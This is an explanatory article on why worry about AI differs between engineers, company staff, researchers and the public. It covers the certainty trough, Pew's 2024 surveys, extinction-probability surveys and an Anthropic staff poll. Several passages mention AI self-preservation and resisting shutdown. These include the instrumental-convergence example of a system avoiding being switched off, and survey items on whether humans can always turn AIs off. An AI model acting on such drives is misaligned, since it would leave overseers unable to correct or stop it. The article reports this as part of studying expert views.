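# Why concern about AI varies with proximity to its consequences

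## What does it mean to be close to AI's consequences?

Concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is worry that computer systems able to write, plan and act will cause harm. The feared harms range from fraud and lost jobs to catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. How much people worry, and about which harms, varies with their relationship to the technology. An engineer who trains AI models, a shareholder in her company, a translator whose customers have switched to a chatbot and a family living beside a data centre all have a stake in AI, but there is no obvious reason for their worries to match. Researchers have studied these differences through surveys, interviews and experiments, and have drawn on older work about how people judge nuclear missiles and climate models.

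A common explanation for why concern about AI varies is how close people are to its consequences. In the simplest version, people whose lives AI disrupts worry most, while those it barely touches and those who earn their living by speeding it up worry little. This is fairly plausible, since most people worry more about a flood in their own street than about one on another continent, and few like to think badly of the work that supports them.

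As it stands, though, the claim that concern about AI varies with proximity to its consequences can't be tested. An AI engineer earns her living by speeding AI up, which could be a reason for her to worry little, but AI can already do a good part of an engineer's work, which could be a reason to worry a lot. Either result would fit the claim, so no survey of engineers could count against it. "Worry" is just as ambiguous, since a person can be calm about her own future and frightened for everyone else's.

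### Kinds of proximity

Proximity here means how close a person is to AI or its effects. There are at least seven kinds, which the table lists along with the position of Dana, a fictional engineer.

| Kind of proximity | Who is near | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Building | People who design, train or test AI systems | Near: she works at a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable models |
| Profiting | People whose income or wealth rises with AI's success | Near: she has a high salary and most of her savings in company shares |
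| Using | People who use AI often | Near: she uses it every working day |
| Job exposure | People with high occupational exposure, meaning that AI can do, or already does, a large share of their job's tasks | Near: she writes code, and so does AI |
| Place | People who live where the effects fall, such as beside a data centre or in a town whose main employer is replacing staff | Far: her suburb has neither |
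| Time | People who expect the large effects soon | Near: she expects them within five years |
| Knowledge of the arguments | People who know the reasoning behind claims of catastrophic risk | Far: she has heard the slogans and never read the case |

Dana's position is less odd than it looks, because some of these kinds of closeness tend to occur together. Someone who builds AI will usually use it and profit from it too. One kind can also change how another affects a person. If AI takes over Dana's job, her shares will probably have gone up, whereas a translator with the same occupational exposure and no shares just loses income. The last two rows of the table differ from the rest because they describe a person's state of mind. Expecting large effects soon may cause worry or may already be part of it, and a study that treats it as a cause has to rule out the second possibility.

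Using AI and having a job exposed to it are also hard to separate in real people. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), an interview study, describes distress among software engineers, who are close to AI in both ways. Participants struggled to keep up with models that changed before they could settle into working habits. Their employers also assessed how "mature" their AI use was, which made things worse because engineers could not tell whether falling behind would hurt their careers. Interviews with this group can't show whether the distress came from using AI or from having an exposed job. A retired hobbyist who uses the same tools would be a useful comparison, since they have no job at risk.

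Psychological distance, a separate idea, is how remote an event *feels* in time, place, likelihood or the people it would affect. Dana sits a few desks away from the people who train the world's most capable models, but an AI catastrophe may still feel to her like something that would happen, if at all, to strangers.

### What "worried" can mean

Surveys often fail to distinguish between expecting large change, personal concern, societal concern, and action. Suppose an interviewer asks Dana about each. She expects AI to transform most office work within ten years, and she is delighted about it. She doesn't fear for her own livelihood (personal concern), because of the shares. She does fear quite a lot for junior programmers and for society at large (societal concern), but she has done nothing about it.

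Dana's place in a ranking of concern about AI would depend on which of the four questions she was asked. When a question is loosely worded, respondents choose for themselves which one to answer. "How worried are you about AI and jobs?" does not specify whose jobs, which matters because people often expect AI to affect others more than themselves. Enthusiastic and alarmed respondents alike would answer yes to "Will AI have a major impact on society?" Catastrophic risk also blurs the line between personal and societal concern, because a person who fears human extinction is worried about both society and herself.

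Action is the hardest of the four to interpret, because leaving a job, giving money or spending evenings on a campaign is harder for some people than for others. An engineer with savings can afford to resign on principle, while a call-centre worker with rent due may be far more worried and do far less. Low participation by a group is therefore weak evidence that its members don't care.

### The certainty trough

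Sociologists of science were arguing about the effects of closeness well before chatbots existed. Denia and Durant (2025), in *Does “distance lends enchantment”?*, describe two rival views. The first is that people who know more about science like it more, so people closer to a technology should like it more. The second comes from the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, who argued that scientific disputes look simple from far away and messy from nearby, so people closer to a technology should like it less. Both views imply a linear relationship between closeness and liking.

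The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) argued in *The Certainty Trough* that trust in a technology does not rise or fall steadily with proximity to it. His main case was the accuracy of American nuclear missiles, which he had studied for an earlier book. Nobody could test a missile on the route it would fly in a war, so the official accuracy figures relied on test flights elsewhere and extensive calculation. People's trust in those figures depended on how close they were to the work that produced them.

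The makers, engineers who developed guidance systems, had substantial doubts. They knew how the accuracy figures were produced, including the judgement calls and the things that had gone wrong. Committed users, who were inside the missile programme or depended on it, had few doubts. They received the figures without that history, and MacKenzie wrote that they "believe what the brochures tell them". Outsiders who disliked the missile programme or backed a rival to it also had strong doubts. They had not seen the engineers' difficulties at first hand, but they had a reason to look for faults. Senator Barry Goldwater, for example, favoured bombers and made the unreliability of missiles an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

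Put distance from the makers along the bottom of a graph and doubt up the side, and the curve starts high, dips at the committed users and climbs again at the outsiders. (The name is a little confusing. The trough is a dip in *doubt*, so it marks the place where certainty is greatest.)

The right-hand end of the curve is its weakest part. A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objected that the bottom axis doesn't measure one thing. Goldwater was further from the guidance laboratories than a missile commander, but that hardly explains his views, since he also had a different idea of how to fight the Cold War. The objection seems right, and it matters for AI. An illustrator campaigning against image generators resembles Goldwater. A pensioner who has never opened a chatbot is at least as far from the makers, but she has no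 rival technology to defend and perhaps no opinion. MacKenzie's curve offers no guidance about people like her, though they make up a large part of any general population survey.

### Are the makers really the doubters?

The left-hand end of the curve has drawn more serious criticism. Shackley and Wynne (1995), in *Integrating knowledges for climate change*, used the trough to think about relations between climate modellers and the researchers who study climate impacts. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), found the trough too simple. She had observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them. The modellers build general circulation models, the large computer simulations used to project climate change.

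Lahsen's criticism is partly that makers and users were hard to tell apart, because the models were produced at many sites and there was no single centre from which to measure distance. More fundamentally, on MacKenzie's curve makers are the best judges of how far to trust their product, but Lahsen found that modellers were sometimes *worse* than certain users at spotting the faults. Meteorologists who wanted to check the models against observations complained to her of the modellers' "fortress mentality". Their complaint is reproduced in *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of climate modelling. In *Credulous Modellers and Suspicious Experimentalists?*, Sundberg (2006) takes Lahsen to imply that modellers have to take their models' credibility for granted because their careers depend on how the models perform.

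On the blog Inkstain, in a discussion of her paper, Lahsen warned that it could be used as a "cheap shot" against modellers. She wrote that the same lapses in scepticism occur wherever people work with models or theories, and she pointed to quotations in her paper in which modellers showed they were well aware of the danger.

Her evidence is also limited because it includes complaints by one side of a professional rivalry about the other, and the two sides may have been applying different tests. Sundberg, who interviewed 19 people at Stockholm University's meteorology department, met a modeller who showed her a diagram with one curve from a simulation and one from measurements. He thought the curves agreed, but said an experimentalist would see disagreement because they were not identical. If the groups differ over what counts as a good model, there may be no neutral way to decide which group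 judges models better.

Makers can also doubt their models in private but sound sure in public. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) drew on 24 interviews with scientists, policy-makers and others, mostly about the models behind Britain's response to the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in livestock. As MacKenzie would expect, the modellers knew their models' weaknesses well. But some feared that if they were fully candid, officials would ignore advice the modellers thought important, and one called it "very dangerous" to start by admitting disbelief in the model. One user was content to assume that scientists had done the checking. Others wanted to know more about the uncertainties, which does not fit MacKenzie's trough, where users have the least doubt.

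### What the two accounts imply for AI

Applied to AI, MacKenzie's account implies that researchers who train models should have more doubts about them than managers who have bought AI systems and built plans around them. Committed critics should also have many doubts. Lahsen's account implies that AI researchers may share the managers' confidence, at least about their own models, and that people one step away, such as outside testers or programmers who have to fix the tools' mistakes, may see the faults most clearly. She would also expect these groups to be hard to separate. Engineers at AI companies use their own models to write code, and a firm that adapts someone else's model for its customers is both a user and a maker.

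The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different kinds of users. MacKenzie's users had committed themselves to the missile, while Lahsen's wanted to test the model and felt shut out. A survey that grouped both as "users" would hide this important difference.

A bigger obstacle is that doubt about a technology differs from concern about it. MacKenzie's missile-makers doubted that the missile would hit its target. The nearest equivalent for AI is doubt about whether it works as advertised, which can raise or lower concern. Someone who thinks AI is unreliable has good reason to worry about its use in hospitals, but less reason to worry about it outwitting humanity. Someone who is sure that AI will soon surpass people at everything may be terrified. Denia and Durant similarly separate how certain people are about a technology from how they feel about it. So the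 trough is better treated as a source of hypotheses than as a forecast of who worries. It yields a clear prediction only about doubt, and only once someone has specified what the doubt is about, such as whether AI is capable or whether its makers can control it.

### What surveys can and cannot show

Much of the evidence on AI and concern comes from cross-sectional surveys, which question many people at one moment and compare groups. Suppose such a survey shows that daily users of AI worry less than people who never use it. Using AI may reduce worry, calmer people may be more likely to start using it, or younger people may both use it more and worry less, without use affecting worry at all. The survey data alone can't show which explanation is right. Statistical adjustment helps account for differences in age or income, but few surveys measure traits like temperament.

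A selection effect is a difference between groups that arises from who joins them, rather than from what membership does to people. Denia and Durant's own study offers a good example. In 2023 they held three one-hour focus groups in the Boston area on deepfakes, manipulated videos of people saying or doing things they never did. Twelve participants had just finished a short museum class on making deepfakes, fourteen were ordinary visitors to the same museum, and thirteen were passers-by near a shopping mall. The class participants were mostly positive about the technology, the museum visitors were ambivalent, and the passers-by were mostly negative. Denia and Durant conclude that, in this case, publics closer to the technology viewed it more positively.

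That may be so, but the people in the class had chosen to spend three evenings learning to make deepfakes, and many had professional reasons to want the skill. They may well have liked the technology before the class began.

The groups differed in other ways too. The class met in February and the passers-by in late May. Between those dates there was a public call for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. The class also began by talking about the course they had just taken, while the other groups first heard a definition of deepfakes that mentioned manipulation. One of the passers-by, in the group labelled most distant, described a client whose voice scammers had copied. That person had probably come closer to the harm deepfakes cause than most of the class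 had. Denia and Durant acknowledge that their study is small and caution against generalising from it. It remains useful as a description of how these people talked, but it can't establish whether taking the class changed anyone's mind.

Selection effects are even harder to isolate inside AI companies, because they can raise or lower the average level of worry among staff. Some people who think AI is dangerous will refuse to work there, while others will join in the hope of making it safer. Employees who become alarmed may resign, which removes them from the next staff survey. The average level of worry at such a company is useful to know, but it reveals little about how working there affects people, including whether their salaries bias their judgement.

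Differences in question wording can also create apparent gaps in concern between groups. Someone who is both excited and concerned about AI will report concern if asked only about concern, but may report excitement if asked to pick one. If one survey asks engineers to pick and another asks the public only about concern, engineers can appear calmer even if both groups feel the same. Comparisons are safest when researchers ask both groups identical questions at about the same time.

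Still, a survey taken at a single point in time can test part of the simple claim about closeness, which is that the people closest to AI's consequences worry most. If a sound survey finds that people with the most exposed jobs are no more worried than anyone else, that description is wrong, whatever the causes. To learn whether closeness itself changes how people feel, researchers have to follow the same people as their circumstances change, or randomly assign who gets the AI tool or who reads the argument.

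## How do AI experts differ from the public, and from each other?

The most useful comparison of AI experts with the public is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Pew, an American polling organisation, asked both groups the same questions in two surveys in 2024. The 5,410 members of the public came from a standing panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, and they answered during one week in August. The 1,013 experts answered between mid-August and the end of October.

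To find the experts, Pew's researchers listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences from 2023 and 2024, emailed them, and accepted anyone who confirmed living in the United States and working on AI or a related subject. The conferences covered research, business, policy and ethics, so the experts might include both people who train models and people who write about how models discriminate. Proximity here means working on AI, either building it or studying it. There is no register of AI experts to weight the answers against, so the figures describe the people who replied and may not hold for the whole field.

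These experts were far more optimistic than the public. Among them, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public. The table gives these and other results. Its figures by domain come from Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, a chapter of the same report.

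| | Experts (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **General outlook** | | |
| Expect a positive effect on the country | 56 | 17 |
| More concerned than excited | 15 | 51 |
| More excited than concerned | 47 | 11 |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76 | 24 |
| **Expect a positive effect on** | | |
| Medical care | 84 | 44 |
| How people do their jobs | 73 | 23 |
| The economy | 69 | 21 |
| School education | 61 | 24 |
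| Arts and entertainment | 48 | 20 |
| News | 18 | 10 |
| Elections | 11 | 9 |
| **Extremely or very concerned about** | | |
| Job losses | 25 | 56 |
| Less connection between people | 37 | 57 |
| Inaccurate information | 70 | 66 |
| Biased decisions | 55 | 55 |
| **Control and regulation** | | |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57 | 55 |
| Worry more that regulation will be too weak than too strong | 56 | About 60 |
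| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55 | 59 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate it well | 53 | 62 |

The share of experts who were hopeful about AI's effect on work, the economy, medicine and schools was 37 to 50 percentage points higher than the share of the public. That gap nearly disappeared for elections and news, because both groups were pessimistic. Experts were more likely than the public to expect AI to harm elections (61% compared with 50%). The two groups worried about false information and biased decisions at similar rates.

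The experts may have trusted the technology more than the people in charge of it. AI might help to find new drugs whoever is in office, but whether it fills an election campaign with fake videos depends on who uses it and who stops them. This doesn't fully explain the experts' views, since the effect of AI on jobs also depends on what employers do with it, and the experts were mostly hopeful about jobs. But 62% of them expected fewer truck drivers within 20 years, compared with 33% of the public.

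Part of the gap is uncertainty among the public. A third of US adults didn't know whether AI would help or harm them personally. The two groups may also have had different things in mind. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that nearly 80% of the experts thought people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of US adults said the same. She added that people don't always know when they are dealing with AI, and that a notable share of those who described its risks in their own words brought up *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. An expert thinking of spam filters and a member of the public thinking of a murderous computer could give different answers about "AI" even if they agreed about both technologies.

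Experts also differed among themselves, and more by gender than by employer. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men, but most of the gap between experts and the public remains after adjusting for gender. If half the experts had been women, and each gender had answered as it did, the expert figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still nearly three times the public's 17%. Experts probably also have more education and higher incomes than the average American, and the percentages don't adjust for either.

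### Are the 2024 figures out of date?

The public half of the 2024 comparison still holds, because the public's overall view of AI has hardly changed since that summer, even though AI has improved a great deal. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Colleen McClain and Eugenie Park, 2026) reports that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026. The figure was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has stayed within two points of that since, although concern among young adults has kept rising.

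The evidence on experts' views is less secure than the evidence on the public's. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of a yearly index of AI statistics, still relies on Pew's 2024 answers to compare the two groups. Researchers may have become warier since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

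That would put researchers fairly close to the public on at least one question. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and eight in ten wanted it to stay under human control. The match is rough, because someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose any attempt to slow it down. Still, it suggests that Pew's question about excitement and concern in daily life doesn't capture everything experts think about AI.

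### Can someone be hopeful about AI and still fear catastrophe?

An AI researcher can expect AI to improve medicine and the economy and also think there is a small chance that it kills everyone, just as a patient can expect an operation to go well and still be frightened by a one-in-twenty chance of dying in it. Pew found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, but only 46% thought it unlikely to cause major harm to humans, so at least 10% expected a positive effect without calling major harm unlikely.

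The public was more worried here too, with 35% calling major harm extremely or very likely, compared with 20% of experts. But "major harm" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction. People who work on catastrophic risk prefer to ask for a probability, and many sum up their view in a single number, "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The definition of "doom" still varies. Some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, so two people with the same view of the future can quote different numbers.

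The best-known survey to ask researchers for such a number is now three years old. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents were randomly assigned different versions of a question about the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% on most versions and 10% on one. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

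These numbers are high for a profession that seemed so optimistic in Pew's survey a year later. The samples differ, and Pew's included people outside technical research, but the results don't contradict each other.

Critics thought the numbers were too high to believe. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covered the complaint that the questions were biased towards alarm, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. If many of the less worried researchers declined, the survey would exaggerate the field's concern. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers she contacted took part. Only one in ten participants said they had been particularly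 interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

Grace makes a good case that activists did not dominate the survey. The meaning of the 5% is less clear. A researcher who has never considered the matter might easily write down 5% to mean "unlikely, but who knows". Grace also recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

Researchers give a very different impression when asked to describe their worries in their own words, as more than 4,000 were in the survey behind *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan et al., 2026). According to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a post by the team's main coder of those answers, only 3% were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, and this worry was not among the top ten.

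It would be easy to conclude that one of these two surveys must be wrong. But a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation as her main worry, because misinformation is already here. Counting people's *top* worry tends to favour harms that are familiar and near, while asking everyone for a probability of extinction brings out worries that few would have raised unprompted. Neither method is a neutral measure of how concerned AI researchers are. (The O'Donovan survey also had a response rate of only 4%, as Grace points out.)

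O'Donovan and colleagues said the early results of their survey "support the hypothesis that 'distance lends enchantment' in AI", the view that a technology looks better from far away (Tech Brew, 2025). Pew's results on daily life suggest the opposite. O'Donovan's team could also compare researchers with the British public on some questions, including one about training data. Among industry researchers, 25% thought companies should be free to train on anything publicly available, against 20% of the public. Academics sided with the public, and were even more likely to want creators' explicit permission. On that question, distance from AI does not predict much, and where respondents work may matter more.

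More recent figures measure the risk of catastrophe, not just extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer, see the panel's results and answer again. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. These estimates can't be compared directly with a 5% chance of extinction, because the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A bad enough cyberattack could cause losses that large without threatening humanity's survival.

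The 2023 survey is still the usual reference point on extinction risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) describes putting the same question to 241 AI models and uses the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. In 2023 researchers also disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better. The majority that Sandle reports for slowing or stopping may mean that researchers have changed their minds since then, or it may come from a different sample and wording.

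### Field's survey of why experts disagree

Estimates of p(doom) range from 99%, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to practically zero, by the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated which beliefs underlie these differences and whether the unworried experts were unfamiliar with the arguments for concern.

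Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 responded, about 10%. Most of the people emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Another hundred or so were doctoral students, and about 20 were Field's LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came through the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Of the respondents, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

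Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. They then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had based the statements on objections that AI experts raised in 42 earlier interviews about catastrophic risk. Two statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the survey as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Finally, respondents read a short passage and rated the statements again.

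Field found two clusters of beliefs that tended to go together. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that humans could always switch off a misbehaving AI. They also wanted AGI sooner. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Safety researchers were more likely to hold these views.

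The next table shows how much safety researchers and academics differed on each statement before they read anything. Some wording is slightly shorter than in the survey.

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare of their own that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 |
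| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 |
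| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 |

The two groups held similar views on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself. They differed much more on whether people could turn it off anyway, and on how soon AGI is likely to matter. If that pattern is real, they disagree less about what advanced AI will be like than about whether humans will be able to control it, and when they will need to.

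Among respondents, 77% said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, because someone can think that the public debate exaggerates a danger and still want engineers to take it seriously.

The clusters Field found are sets of beliefs that tend to go together, which doesn't mean that AI experts belong to two opposing camps. The academics' average answers are mostly near the middle of the scale. If their answers had been spread evenly over the five options, the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers scatter around the average, would have been about 1.4. On all nine statements it was lower, between 1.03 and 1.32. These figures don't fit a field divided between strong agreement and strong disagreement, though they would fit one with milder camps.

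The sample of safety researchers is also very small. Every mean in their column is a multiple of 1/7 (1.86 is 13/7, rounded), so it probably describes seven people, most of them from one fellowship. Their answers are unsurprising for people who work on AI safety, but a group this small can't represent the whole profession.

### Does ignorance explain calm?

Field claims that some experts are sceptical about catastrophic risk more because they don't know the research than because they have considered its premises and rejected them. Dana, who has never read the case for catastrophic risk, is one such expert. If Field is right, reading the arguments would make calm experts more concerned.

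The evidence comes mainly from two technical terms. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain sub-goals whatever their main goal is. For example, a system built only to prove theorems has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't prove anything while off. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their human supervisors.

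Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Respondents who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks were overstated (r = −0.23). Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 41% of the rest.

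A correlation of −0.23 is weak on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Knowing the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. With a sample of 111, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40.

The contrast between 15% and 41% depends on very few people, although it looks stronger. About 23% of respondents knew scalable oversight well, which is 20 to 25 people, so only three or four of them agreed that we can always turn AIs off. The seven safety researchers were probably all in this group, and none of them can have agreed, because a single "agree" would have pushed their average above 1.29. Without them, the share who agreed rises from 15% to a little over 20%. That is still about half the figure for everyone else, but if about two to four more people had agreed, there would be no gap.

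Many experts also seem to know the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term well. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation would emerge in advanced AI, which is much of what the term describes. The familiarity questions may therefore partly measure who spends time with AI safety researchers.

Even if the link is real, it could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to seek out the literature. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found high levels of worry among people interested enough to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event began, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. AI researchers had answered a similar question in 2023 with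 a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The wording had changed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but the roughly tenfold difference in medians most likely has a lot to do with who chooses to attend such an event. Some attendees had no doubt read about the subject before, so the figures can't settle whether reading or worry came first.

Field's survey included a small experiment to test whether calm experts were calm only because nobody had shown them the argument for worrying. Each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; an older essay about dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy; and a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction.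 Concern rose slightly among those who read the warnings, but too little for Field to rule out chance.

That is weak evidence against the ignorance explanation. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes also gives people much less knowledge than experts have.

The 2023 survey offers a better test because it had far more respondents. Grace looked separately at researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning they had discussed the subject a few times at most. If not having thought about the subject made researchers less worried, this group should have given a lower probability of extinction. AI Impacts reports that their median was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Answers to such questions bunch at round numbers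 like 5% and 10%, so equal medians can hide a modest difference. Even so, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most unworried researchers would become alarmed if they thought about the subject.

Experts can be calm about AI for reasons other than ignorance. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, describes a professional habit of caution. Earlier AI researchers promised far more than they could deliver, and this gave them a bad reputation during the "AI winters" that followed. Academics responded by concentrating on rigorous results and avoiding predictions. A researcher trained in that tradition might know the arguments about catastrophic risk quite well and still regard them as the sort of speculation that once embarrassed the field. The essay also mentions colleagues who readily agree that AI will soon surpass people at every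 cognitive task, but who "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". Ignorance can't explain their calm, since they already expect the enormous change that the arguments start from.

Field's results also suggest that not all knowledge of AI makes experts worry more. The more concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, especially its harder technical ideas. Perhaps hands-on experience with systems that fail in mundane ways makes an AI takeover seem far-fetched. Or perhaps people who spend time reading about the control of future AI have less left for statistics. An expert can be close to the building of AI but far from the arguments about its dangers, or the reverse. In this small sample, proximity to the technical work went with less concern, and proximity to the arguments went with more.

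## What do people inside AI companies expect and fear?

Pew and Field found most of their experts through research conferences, so their surveys are a poor guide to what employees think at the few companies that train the most capable models. Like Dana, these employees are close to AI in several ways.

The best figures on them come from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the answers of 1,334 Anthropic employees with those of 10,980 US adults, who answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. The staff survey was an internal poll with replies from every department. For the public, the polling company Morning Consult used an online panel that people sign up to themselves, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Weighting can't correct for everything that is unusual about people who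 join online panels, and adults who don't use the internet are missing altogether. (These details appear in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study and its appendix.)

Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They were asked to consider only what would be technically possible, not whether anyone would use AI that way. Other questions covered how widely people would adopt AI, how much it could do unsupervised, how much time it saves, and whether workers who lose their jobs would find new ones. Half the public gave forecasts for 2027 and half for 2030, while all the staff gave forecasts for 2030.

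The table gives the main results. The unemployment figures come from Sina's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of their own working time that they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% (workers) |
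| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
| Unemployment rate that most expect in 2030 | Above 12% | About 8% or less |
| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The gap on Nobel-level discoveries is probably a little wider than it looks. Between 12% and 21% of public respondents answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left them out. Counting them would have lowered the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

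Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth figures by feeding each person's answers into an economic model, so the figures aren't anyone's own forecast. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the model. AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity but forces some workers to look for jobs in other occupations. In the paper's "extreme" scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

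The median employee's answers imply even faster growth than that, at 17.1% a year. At this rate, the US economy would double about every four and a half years. It grew by 2.2% in 2025. An employee who gave these answers might well be startled by the result, since people can hold several beliefs without working out what they imply together.

### What do staff and the public disagree about?

The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today. Their disagreement was about the next four years.

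Sacher and colleagues also found that, among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their own job by 2030 tended to expect higher unemployment across the country. The link was about equally strong in both groups. The researchers concluded that the groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, and don't seem to have different theories of the labour market.

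Most of the staff expected unemployment above 12%, higher than the 10% it reached after the 2008 financial crisis. This suggests that AI engineers who expect machines to take over most work don't assume that everyone will be fine. If members of the public came to share the staff's view of how capable AI will be, many of them would presumably expect similar unemployment.

However, some people give higher numbers than others whatever the question, and that habit alone would create a link between the two answers. An equally strong link also doesn't show that employees allow for how unusual their own jobs are. An Anthropic programmer may be right that AI will do 80% of her work and still learn very little from that about plumbers' jobs. If employees like her took this into account, they would lower their unemployment forecasts, but the link between the two answers could stay the same.

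The groups disagree about how useful a capable AI is, as well as how capable AI will become. When the researchers broke down the gap in implied growth, beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to it. Two people can agree that AI can draft a contract and still disagree about whether it saves ten minutes or a day once someone has checked the draft.

### Do staff fear what they expect?

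People who expect more change do not necessarily fear it. An employee who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may be thinking of a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Even 12% unemployment worries someone less if she thinks it will be brief or that the government will share out the gains. Sacher and colleagues set out to measure expectations, so evidence about fear has to come from other sources.

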